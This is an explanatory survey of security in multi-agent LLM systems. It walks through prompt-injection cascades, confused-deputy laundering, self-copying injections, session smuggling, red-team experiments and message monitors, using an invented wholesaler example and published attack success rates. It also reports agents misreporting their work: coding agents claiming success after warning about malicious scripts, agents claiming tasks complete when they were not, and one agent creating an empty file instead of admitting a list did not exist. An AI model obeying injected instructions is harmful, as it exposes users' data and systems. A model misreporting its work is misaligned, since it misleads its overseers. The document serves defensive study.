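# Detecting malicious code and data-theft requests passed between LLM agents, and the chains of responses they set off

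## What agents send each other, and what makes a message suspicious

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, and an agent is a program that uses an LLM to choose actions, such as calling a tool or writing to another agent, to carry out a task. Companies and private users now run agents in groups that exchange requests, code, files and answers. These groups have a security problem that a lone agent does not, because one harmful message, perhaps an email from a stranger, can lead a legitimate agent to send a harmful message to the next agent, which has good reason to trust the sender. A cascade is a series of messages and actions that starts this way, with each step causing the next. To detect a cascade, defenders have to judge messages that mostly come from legitimate agents and mostly look like office work.

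Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few connected agents to each other on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a job. Agents that serve different employees also came into contact by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) caution that a weakness found in a benchmark may not be common in real deployments.

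### Agents, tools and orchestrators

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again, while software around the model turns its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of the next action as

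aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

where f is the model, p the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ the record of earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ the agent's stored memory. A stranger's email enters this formula as the result of an earlier action (the agent opened an inbox), and the model reads it as text alongside the user's request. Nothing in the formula keeps orders apart from reading matter. Prompt injection exploits this gap: an attacker places text in a web page or an email, and the agent that reads it follows the text as an instruction. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) gives the email-summarising agent as a well-studied case, in which researchers have repeatedly hidden instructions in a message and seen the summariser act on them.

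A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database, a mail program or a place to run scripts. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool call as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or act on information. This includes harmless-looking lookups as well as bank transfers. They want permission to be checked at the moment of the tool call, because that is when the model's text affects the outside world. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools.

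An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and passes the parts to other agents, called workers. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which only the orchestrator has information about all the other agents, and each worker has no information that the others exist. A worker under an attacker's influence therefore has little information about the system it could harm. However, the whole job depends on the orchestrator as a single point of control.

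### Routes from one agent to another

Yang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, group decisions or delegated actions. The definition doesn't depend on the number of underlying models.

Direct messages are the most obvious route for malicious content to pass between agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides what agents exchange into data, which is the material they produce, and metadata, which is their status reports, error messages and progress updates. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent to call next, so a false error report can redirect the work even if the system guards its documents well.

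Agents also affect one another through shared files, without sending messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case with no attacker from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Instead of reporting that no list existed, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans told them there was none. The effect can last even longer when agents have long-term memory. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of an open-source framework whose agents have such memory, warns that harmful text stored there can keep shaping an agent's plans after the source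 of the text has disappeared.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that an agent that delegates part of a task hands over authority as well as data, and the recipient may then use that authority for someone else's purpose. Files and plain messages may lack this authority. Yang and colleagues locate the recurring failure in the handovers. Each exchange can be valid by itself, yet a summary or a change of format along the way drops the origin, purpose or scope that a later check would need.

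### A worked example

Tarn Stationery is an invented wholesaler with 240 customers and five agents. Intake reads email from outside the company, and Orchestrator assigns work. Records reads the customer database, which holds entries such as "Customer 017, Bellweather Café, account 0000-1117". Mailer sends outgoing email, and Coder runs scripts. Each morning an accounts clerk tells Orchestrator to deal with the new email. On the last day of the month, the clerk also orders a refund run, for which Records gives Orchestrator the names and account numbers of all customers. The example below takes place one morning in the middle of the month.

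- M1: An outsider who poses as an auditor emails the company. The email carries an instruction to collect the customers' bank details and send them to an outside address. A script comes with it.
- M2: Intake passes the instruction to Orchestrator as a task, in its own words: the auditor needs the customer bank list.
- M3: Orchestrator asks Records for the list and gives "reply to the auditor's email" as the purpose.
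- M4: Records replies with 240 names and account numbers.
- M5: Orchestrator gives Mailer the list and the outside address, and tells it to send the list there.
- M6: Mailer sends it.

The story has two branches.

- M7: Instead of sending M4, Records refuses and sends Orchestrator a warning that quotes the request, including phrases that go back to the attacker's email.
- M8: Orchestrator hands Coder the script from the email, which a covering note describes as a formatting tool. When the script runs, it copies company files to an outside server.

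The attacker writes only M1. Honest agents write the other messages, and the attacker needs no password or access to any of those agents. The scenario resembles a system that Naik and colleagues tested, in which four of the five models were vulnerable to at least one version of such an attack.

### Three kinds of suspicious message

A message is suspicious if a check flags it as likely to cause or carry harm, though the check can be wrong.

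A malicious request asks an agent to do something harmful, such as handing over protected data. M1, M2, M3 and M5 are all malicious requests. "Malicious" describes what the message asks for and doesn't imply that the sender is malicious, since Intake and Orchestrator only do the jobs their owner gave them.

A payload is the part of a message that does harm when the recipient runs, opens or obeys it. The script in M8 is an obvious example. The instruction in M1 is also a payload, because it has no effect until an agent obeys it.

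A leaking response is a reply that gives protected data to an unauthorised recipient or for an unauthorised purpose. M4 leaks data within the company, and M6 leaks data outside it by replying to the attacker's email. A message can be of more than one kind. For example, M5 is a malicious request that also carries the bank list to Mailer.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in the position of Records and Mailer has been called a "confused deputy" since 1988. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had a licence to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it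 the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had a licence for the directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The compiler has one authority from the user who runs it and another from the company, and it has no way to specify which it is using for a given write. He considers making the compiler check the file name but rejects the idea because some users may have a legitimate reason to write to SYSX and the billing file is not the only sensitive one. His remedy is a capability, a single reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. A user could then pass on only the rights they already had. *DelegateGuard* applies this principle to agents, with permissions that hold for one purpose.

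In M3, Orchestrator is in the same position as the compiler was. The clerk has authorised it to ask Records for data, but its task comes from a stranger, and it uses the clerk's authority to carry out the stranger's task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the pattern: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that lacks a permission can ask another that has it, and the second agent treats the request as sanctioned. They consider LLM agents especially prone to this because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They advise defenders never to treat an earlier agent's output as proof of authorisation. Triedman and colleagues compare the process to laundering, because an honest agent takes in the attacker's request and passes it on as its own trusted output. At Tarn, this laundering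 happens in M2.

### Eight messages, labelled twice

Laundering matters for detection because many checks look at little besides the text. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes what it calls a myopic monitor, a model that is given a single message and told to judge it in isolation. The monitor's criteria for blocking include phrases that try to cancel an agent's earlier instructions, and requests for sensitive data. The table below shows what a careful reader might conclude about the Tarn messages from the text alone, and then from the text plus its origin, recipient and purpose.

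| Message | From the text alone | With origin, recipient and purpose known |
|---|---|---|
| M1, outsider to Intake | Suspicious: an email tells its reader to send out bank details | Malicious request from a sender with no authority over the agents |
| M2, Intake to Orchestrator | Routine: a task summary | Malicious request: the task comes from M1 and the clerk never set it |
| M3, Orchestrator to Records | Unclear: the data is sensitive, but the refund run needs the same list | Malicious request: the list is to go to an outsider |
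| M4, Records to Orchestrator | Routine: a table in answer to a colleague's request | Leaking response: Orchestrator may not have account numbers for this purpose |
| M5, Orchestrator to Mailer | Unclear: companies do send lists to auditors | Malicious request that also leaks the list to Mailer |
| M6, Mailer to outsider | Suspicious: account numbers in outgoing mail | Leaking response: the data reaches the attacker |
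| M7, Records to Orchestrator | Suspicious: it repeats the attacker's phrases | Harmless: it warns, asks for nothing and contains no bank details |
| M8, Orchestrator to Coder | Unclear: a script with a plausible description | Payload: the script comes from the attacker and the clerk's task needs none |

M4 and M7 show why wording alone is not enough to judge a message. On the last day of the month, Records legitimately sends Orchestrator a table with exactly the same contents as M4, so a monitor can't tell the two apart by their wording. M7 is a useful warning, but a monitor that searches for the attacker's phrases would block it before it reached Orchestrator.

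Siu and colleagues give the example of a command to delete a file, which is a legitimate clean-up when it comes from the user but destroys data when a stranger has planted it. They argue that security is a relation between an action and its context, so a defence that ignores the context cannot separate the two cases "regardless of its sophistication". They list four things to verify: whether the agent is pursuing an authorised task, whether the action serves that task, whether the instruction came from an authorised source, and whether the data stays within permitted bounds. M3 fails the third check and M4 fails the fourth.

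Their argument is sound as far as it goes, but the right-hand column of the table assumes information that a real check has to obtain. Siu and colleagues present the functions that would supply it as ideals that may have no perfect implementation. At Tarn, the origin is already hard to recover after M2 because Intake rewrote the email as a task. One response is to record provenance, meaning where a message or piece of data came from and what it derives from. *Agentic AI Defense* describes systems that label everything a tool returns as untrusted and don't let it trigger a sensitive action, whatever it says.

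### When a message leaks

A message m leaks data if it contains an item that its recipient r is not allowed to have for the stated purpose u. If D(m) is the set of data items in m, and A(r, u) is the set of items r is allowed to have for u, then m leaks data when D(m) ⊈ A(r, u).

At Tarn, the orchestrator is allowed names, account numbers and amounts for a refund run, but only names and order statuses for a reply to an outside email. Message M4 is a leak because it carries account numbers for an email reply, though the same table would be allowed on refund day.

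Researchers define the rule in several ways. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) starts with a vault of sensitive fields and the subset that a task requires, which can differ by channel. It counts a leak when a message contains a field outside that subset or something close enough to it in meaning, so a paraphrase can also count. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) instead lists, for each fact, the recipients who may learn it. Both draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. One consequence is that the same content can be appropriate for one recipient but not another, and *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents on this.

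The rule does not depend on whether the sender was allowed to read the data. Records is allowed to read every account number in the database, but that does not determine whether M4 is suspicious. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that call outside services: permission to see information does not include permission to send it to a third party in a request. A disclosure must be appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task.

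El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak between a company's own agents as a real leak, though one can object that a message like M4 never leaves the company. They separate exposure, leakage and actual harm, and accept that an agent must handle some sensitive data to be useful. But systems log and store internal messages, and an intruder or an infrastructure provider may reach the copies. They also cite data-protection law, which in several jurisdictions limits internal sharing to what a task needs. At Tarn there is also a practical reason to call M4 a leak, because once Orchestrator has the list, only a check on M5 or M6 can keep it from the attacker.

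The rule can fail in two ways. First, the stated purpose may be false. If M3 had named the refund run as its purpose, M4 would have passed, so a check has to compare the stated purpose with what the clerk actually ordered. Second, the rule considers what a message "contains", but a message can reveal more than that. *PrivacyFlow* includes cases in which an agent omits a fact but gives enough context for the recipient to deduce it, and Yang and colleagues report work in which several permitted views reveal protected information when combined. D(m) should therefore include whatever the recipient can deduce, which depends on what the recipient already knows.

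### Descent from an attack

Messages M2 to M8 all descend from M1. Each deserves close inspection because an attacker who asks for data sometimes gets it, but descent from M1 does not prove that a message leaks data. Refusals, error messages, requests for clarification and warnings to a supervisor also descend from the request that prompted them. M7 is especially difficult for an automatic check because it descends from the attack and shares some of its words.

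Descent from a malicious request can make a reply much more likely to leak data without being a reliable test for leaks. In an invented example, agents send 10,000 replies, of which 100 descend from malicious requests. Of those 100, 40 leak data, as do 99 (1 per cent) of the other 9,900. Descent therefore raises the chance of a leak from 1 per cent to 40 per cent. But a check that marked every descendant as a leak would be wrong about 60 of the 100. It would also catch only 40 of the 139 leaks, about 29 per cent, because the other 99 do not descend from malicious requests.

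El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a leak of that last sort in a healthcare workflow. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Agents can over-share in this way without an attacker. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 tasks built around everyday office applications and measured leaks in 32.5 to 94.4 per cent of single runs, depending on the agent. Skill at completing tasks did not guarantee discretion, which is evidence against expecting agents to leak less just because they become more capable.

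Safeguards can also block harmless work. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that allows or denies an agent's actions based on their authority and the origin of their data. The gate denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, partly because legitimate work also copies and transforms material whose origin looks doubtful.

Surapani and colleagues propose separating the two questions with one graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it can flow. Both would be checked before an agent acts. In the content graph, M4 and M7 come from the same request, but the permissions allow Orchestrator to read a warning and do not allow it to receive 240 account numbers for this purpose.

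## How one accepted message produces the next

A typical cascade has five steps. Untrusted text enters the system, and the agent that reads it restates it as its own report or task. The next agent trusts the sender, an agent with more authority acts, and the result becomes input for other agents. Each step loses evidence, especially the origin of the instruction. Agents seldom pass on their sources, which makes it hard to graph where content came from.

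### What disappears at each step

The evidence is most complete when M1 reaches Tarn. The mail program has the sender's address, the exact wording and the script, so a check at this point can use all three. Once Intake's model has read the email, only the model's own judgement keeps it from treating the email as an order.

In M2, Intake restates the email as a task. It omits that the request came from an outsider, not the clerk, and that nobody has confirmed the sender is an auditor. It also omits the attacker's wording, which a phrase filter would need. Sometimes the requester wants the origin hidden. In an experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a student asked a mutual acquaintance to invite someone to a gathering and to conceal the student's part in it. In one configuration, the acquaintance's agent complied and the invited person accepted.

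Warnings can disappear in the same way. In several experiments by Triedman and colleagues, a coding agent recognised a script as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the script.

The third step depends on how far Orchestrator trusts Intake. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested this kind of trust by having one agent ask another to run a harmful command. Every model tested ran it and still answered the user's ordinary questions correctly, so the user had no sign of trouble. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a much lower success rate, 31 per cent, for four ways of passing injected instructions between agents, with 50 trials of each. The two figures come from different systems and attacks, so neither is a general rate of trust between agents. But even 31 per cent is high for messages between agents, which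 filters on outside input never inspect.

In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), putting the sending agent's name in front of every message, with no other defence, reduced the success rate of attacks by only 5 per cent. Lee and Tiwari note that a model can follow an injected instruction even when the surrounding text gives its source. The label also names only the latest sender, so on M3 it would correctly read "Orchestrator" but wouldn't help Records.

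Records and Mailer then act as confused deputies, using authority that the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations by the security company Trail of Bits, attributes this to high-privilege agents trusting unchecked output from low-privilege ones.

The user's own task may continue normally while an attack unfolds. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) assembled 479 pairs of runs, each with a harmless run and an attacked version that preserved the user's task. The injected material passed through files, memory, tool calls and delegated work before a harmful action followed. A reviewer can establish afterwards that a run contained an attack without knowing at which action a live monitor had enough evidence to step in.

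Finally, the result of one action becomes input for the next, as when the table in M4 supplies the contents of M5. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a browsing agent read an attacker's instruction on a web page and saved it to memory as a user preference. When the user later asked about a different page, the agent followed that instruction and passed code from the new page to another agent, which ran it. Another demonstration used a loop in which the code-running agent created a web page and the browsing agent read it.

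Trail of Bits suggests attaching a provenance record to each input, adding to it as the input moves through the system, and using software outside the LLM to block forbidden routes. At Tarn, such a record would link M3 to an outsider's email.

### Malicious code in three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues measured how often a whole cascade succeeds. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, at near-default settings. For AutoGen they tried three orchestrators: Magentic-One, which keeps a ledger of the task; Selector, which is similar but has no ledger; and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, though Gemini did not work in Crew AI.

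In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download a file, and the attack used false error messages to present running a file as the way to read it. The script would have given an outsider control of the computer, but the researchers altered the agent that runs code to record a success instead of running it. They tested each combination of three kinds of error message and two wordings of the user's request ten times, giving 60 trials for each model in each set-up.

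The table shows how often systems built on GPT-4o would have run the malicious code in this experiment and in one where the user asked about a file already on the computer.

| Framework and orchestrator | Web page | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 97% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 95% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 87% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 68% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 8% |

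The web attack succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the orchestrator. MetaGPT was the set-up most vulnerable to the web attack and least vulnerable to the local file attack, so a single figure can't describe how safe a framework is.

The same systems resisted simpler attacks. Three prompt-injection texts from earlier research succeeded in no more than 1 per cent of trials, and systems built on GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly. The cascade avoided this resistance because no agent had to accept an openly harmful order. One agent reported an error, and the orchestrator looked for a way round it, as a good orchestrator would with a real error.

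A refusal by one agent did not reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. Another agent then wrote some as an example, with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. Data theft succeeded less often than running malicious code, probably because it took more steps. In Crew AI with GPT-4o throughout, the success rates in web trials were 27 per cent for data theft and 62 per cent for running code.

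These percentages come from 2024 models and are not estimates for current systems. A practical lesson about automated log review may last longer. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the logs and classify the runs, it missed far too many of the cases they were looking for.

### Instructions that copy themselves

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known prompt injection attacks by date and finds that they grew from two stages in 2023 to five. The first five-stage attack was Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024. It entered an assistant through an email, remained in the user's email database and copied itself into messages to other users.

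Later that year, Lee and Tiwari applied the idea to agents within one system. Their injected text contained a harmful task, an instruction to repeat the whole text to the next agent, and a space for data the agents collected. Agents with different tools could then carry out a theft together. One read the infected document, another fetched personal data, and a third wrote code to send it to the attacker.

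Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the message history, because an instruction that did not copy itself often failed to get past the second agent. When all the agents shared the full history, the non-copying version was on average about 8 per cent better at data theft in larger groups. Lee and Tiwari suggest this was because copying gave the agents an extra task they could fail at. They also found that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at ignoring the attacks but carried them out more reliably when it accepted them.

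In a second experiment, 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, and one of them started out infected. With I infected agents out of N, random pairing gives on average

p × I × (N − I) / (N − 1)

new infections per turn, where p is the chance that an uninfected partner accepts the instruction. This produces logistic growth, which is almost exponential at first and slows as fewer uninfected agents remain. Lee and Tiwari observed this pattern. The infection reached all of 10 agents by turn 4.7 and all of 20 by turn 6.3. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number infected can at most double, so even a perfect infection would need four turns for 10 agents and five for 20.

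The spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, and the infected text manipulated the score that ranked memories by importance. Without this manipulation, the infection died out after three turns. All the agents also ran the same model. The experiment therefore shows that such text can spread quickly under favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in practice.

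### Where five models stopped an injection

An attack's overall success rate doesn't show where the failed attempts stopped. In 950 runs with five models, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique marker in each injected instruction and looked for it at four stages. An instruction was "exposed" when a tool returned it to the first agent, "persisted" when that agent wrote it to shared memory, "relayed" when a second agent read it there, and "executed" when the marker appeared in an outgoing message.

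In the main relay test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, which the second agent used. Every model was exposed to the injection. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3, the marker passed through all four stages in every run. GPT-5-mini wrote it to memory in 3 of 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of 40 runs, because their summaries kept the page's content but dropped the injected instruction. Wang and Zhang conclude that the choice of model matters most where agents write to shared memory, since a clean summary protects every agent that later reads it.

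The same model may be less careful when reading another model's memory. In a small follow-up with PDF files, Claude Haiku received memory that another model had poisoned, and it carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with agents scrutinizing another agent's notes less than a web page. The way the instruction is written to memory may matter too. When reading memory, GPT-4o-mini ignored instructions that GPT-4o-mini had written but obeyed those that DeepSeek had written. Wang and Zhang suspect that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini weakened it by paraphrasing.

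The route by which instructions reached the model also made a large difference. DeepSeek obeyed none of the 24 instructions that were already in memory when it started work, but all 8 that arrived in a tool's response. Testing only one route would have made DeepSeek look either completely safe or completely unsafe.

A marker is an imperfect measure because it tracks copied text. An agent that restates an instruction in its own words can drop the marker but keep the request, as Intake does in M2. For Claude, no marker reached memory in the relay test, but whether the summaries were clean also depends on what they said.

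Wang and Zhang tried a keyword filter on memory writes as well. It stopped every injection from a PDF in small tests, but none from web pages in the relay with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. They attribute its failures to harmful records that were in memory before the session began. This does not explain the failure in the relay, where the agent wrote the record during the session.

A live monitor would have had little time to react. GPT-4o-mini typically carried out an instruction one step after reading it, though some DeepSeek runs finished the user's whole task first and acted up to 12 steps later. In one scenario, the researchers measured how far GPT-4o-mini's wording had drifted from the user's task, and the drift increased only at the harmful step. Afterwards, they identified the correct source in all 22 compromised runs they examined by matching words in outgoing messages to earlier tool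 results. This method works only if the agents preserve enough of the original words.

### Extra instructions in an open session

In these experiments the attacker controls a document, but an attacker may instead control one of the agents. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described this case in October 2025 as "agent session smuggling". An agent sends a normal request to a remote agent that belongs to someone else. Before answering, the remote agent adds further requests to the same session, and the first agent treats them as part of the job. The remote agent then returns the expected answer.

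Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant revealed its settings and the user's earlier conversation. The log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary user would probably have seen only the answer. In the second, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered.

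Proof of identity is not enough to prevent this. A signed credential can show that the reply comes from the agent the assistant called, but that agent may itself be malicious or compromised. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use the technique, and two demonstrations do not provide a success rate. Unit 42 also considers the risk lower when one owner controls all the agents, as at Tarn.

### A number for the spread

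When each affected agent contacts several others, a cascade can grow like an epidemic. Suppose that an agent accepts a harmful message and sends it on to c others. An inspector, meaning a component that reads messages between agents, intercepts a share d of these messages, so c × (1 − d) arrive. Each recipient complies with probability p. The average number of newly affected agents is therefore

R = c × p × (1 − d)

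With c = 4, p = 0.5 and no interception, R is 2. One affected agent leads on average to two more, then four, then eight. The chain dies out on average if R is below 1, which requires d > 1 − 1/(c × p), so here the inspector must catch more than half of the messages. If it catches 60 per cent, R falls to 0.8, and the average total number of affected agents, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If it catches 75 per cent, the average total is 2.

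R measures spread rather than damage. The theft at Tarn passes from one agent to the next, so c is 1 and R can't exceed 1, but the bank list still leaves the company if every agent complies. If the theft needs four independent decisions to comply, each with a probability of 0.9, it succeeds about 66 per cent of the time.

The formula is useful for comparing designs but poor at predicting real cascades, which break several of its assumptions. It assumes that agents decide independently, but Yang and colleagues point out that agents with the same model, prompt or sources can behave alike. Suppose an instruction has an even chance of working on every agent or on none. The average p is still 0.5, but when the instruction works on every agent, p is 1 and the inspector must catch more than 75 per cent of messages instead of 50.

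The inspector's mistakes may also be correlated. If it misses one copy of a self-copying text, it will probably miss the next identical copy. And d is zero on any route the inspector does not cover, such as a shared file, however well it performs elsewhere.

The number of contacts, c, also varies. Tarn's Orchestrator can write to every other agent, while a worker can write only to Orchestrator, so an average c understates how important it is to check Orchestrator's messages. In a small group, c falls as fewer unaffected agents remain, but some systems create new agents while they run, which adds new targets.

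An instruction stored in long-term memory can later restart a chain that seemed to have ended. A malicious agent in an open session can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

### Inherited, amplified and combined harm

Yang and colleagues classify failures in a group of agents by how much they depend on interaction between the agents. An inherited effect stays largely the same without the interaction. An amplified effect can occur without it, but interaction makes the effect more likely, more widespread, longer lasting or more damaging. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine. A fourth category covers properties that exist only between agents, such as collusion.

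One could test for this at Tarn by giving a single agent the mailbox, the customer database and the mail program, then sending it M1. If it sent out the bank list as often as the group did, the harm would be inherited. If it did so less often, the group would have amplified the harm. If it never did, the harm would seem to need the combination of agents.

The type of harm affects where a check should go. Making Intake more resistant to injection can reduce inherited harm, and limiting how far messages travel can reduce amplified harm. Combined harm needs a check that examines several messages together, because each may be acceptable on its own.

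*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* describes an attack in which an adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday, then combined the answers into the professor's calendar for the week. Each request looked harmless, and no agent saw the others' conversations. In every run, the professor's agent also named the events on the calendar, which the question didn't require. Better judgement by that agent would have reduced the harm, but the combined replies would still have shown when the professor was free or busy.

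Triedman and colleagues found that some multi-agent systems ran malicious code after an agent had refused to produce it. This also looks like harm caused by combining agents, but they compared their attacks with different texts in the same systems, so we don't know what one agent with all the tools would have done with the same web page. In Lee and Tiwari's experiment, the thefts needed three agents partly because the researchers had divided the tools among three.

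Comparing the group with a single agent would settle such cases, but Yang and colleagues found that only six of 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects made that comparison.

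## Cascades seen in live and long-running groups of agents

A short experiment with a few agents can show that a cascade is possible, but it reveals little about agents that run for days, keep memories and belong to different people. In 2026 several research teams staged attacks on such groups, choosing the first message and watching what followed. Separately, one researcher found flaws in software that companies and governments had already released. Among real incidents, the July attack on the company Hugging Face involved the most agents, and it began without an outside attacker.

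### A relay game on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for human owners. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and spend money from a wallet. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversation history and reputations based on one another's votes.

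In one test, the attacker sent a single agent a message, framed as a relay game, that told it to fetch private data from its owner's wallet, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did this. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' owners.

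Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R, the average number of agents that each affected agent newly affects, could not exceed 1. The message still reached the whole group because every agent complied. After it reached the sixth agent, no new agents were left and R fell to zero, but the loop kept costing money. The action limits ended the attack without detecting it, and they would also have stopped a busy legitimate agent.

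### An attacker who never contacts the victim

The relay message asked openly for private data and for forwarding, which a text filter could look for. Another of Microsoft's tests gave a filter much less to detect. An owner had entrusted an agent called Bob with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker told another agent, Charlie, that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's set-up and report back. Charlie turned this short order into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Bob disclosed all four items over five messages, and Charlie passed them to the attacker.

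Charlie did what Intake does at Tarn when it writes M2. Bob saw a plausible request from a fellow agent, with no trace of the attacker. Microsoft Research concludes that only someone who can trace messages across the whole network can see this pattern. Detecting the attacker's role does require that view, but a check on Bob's replies could still have caught the leak, because an agent that helps with set-up doesn't need a medical schedule, whoever asked it to help.

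Some agents try to protect themselves by checking a request with other agents. The attacker exploited this by registering three agents with official-sounding names. All three wrote to each victim about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as agents who could confirm it. One victim received messages from all three within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and message counts. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. The owners did not know about either event. Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". Three confirmations are stronger evidence than one only if the senders are independent, which the platform's ordinary registration process did not establish.

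### False alarms and useful ones

The attacker also persuaded one agent to post a false claim in the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and nothing in the activity pointed to the attacker. Some of the agents invented evidence, and the agent that made the claim wrote 108 of the comments. One agent that objected to the "witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

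This post had the form of a security warning, like M7 at Tarn, but it was false. If a system trusted every warning and automatically cut off the accused agent, an attacker could use false warnings to remove honest agents. A warning needs evidence that someone can check, such as the original request.

Honest warnings spread on the platform too. One agent, whose only relevant instruction was to protect its owner's private data, gradually began posting about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Microsoft Research calls these early signs of defence, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the manifesto, so the size of the effect is unknown.

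It also claims that nobody could reproduce any of these patterns by testing agents in isolation. This is clearly true of the forum pile-on, which requires many agents, but only partly true of the relay game. The network increased the number of leaks from one to six, but the whole chain depended on agents' willingness to give wallet data to a stranger who messaged them, which can be tested with a single agent.

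### Attacks that lasted for days

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents for longer and with fewer restrictions on what the testers tried. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, file systems and lasting memory, and could run commands. In the eleven cases the study describes, agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to other agents.

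In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The coding agents that Triedman and colleagues tested also gave misleading reports. A defender who reconstructs a cascade from the agents' reports alone will repeat such errors, so records from the tools and the operating system are also needed. *Agents of Chaos* is an exploratory study that presents selected cases along with some failed attempts. It shows what can go wrong with agents that have these powers, but its cases can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed.

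The popular-science site Techno-Science describes an even longer experiment, which ran for 16 days in eight small virtual worlds. Each world had ten agents that could use tools, talk to one another and store memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information, and exposed agents' private memories to other agents. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks. In every world that the false information affected, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it.

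Some agents recognised the content with hidden instructions as dangerous and warned their neighbours, but then continued to interact with it. Agents also stored some of the instructions in their memories. In one case, agents that had stored a malicious address opened it again about 46 hours later.

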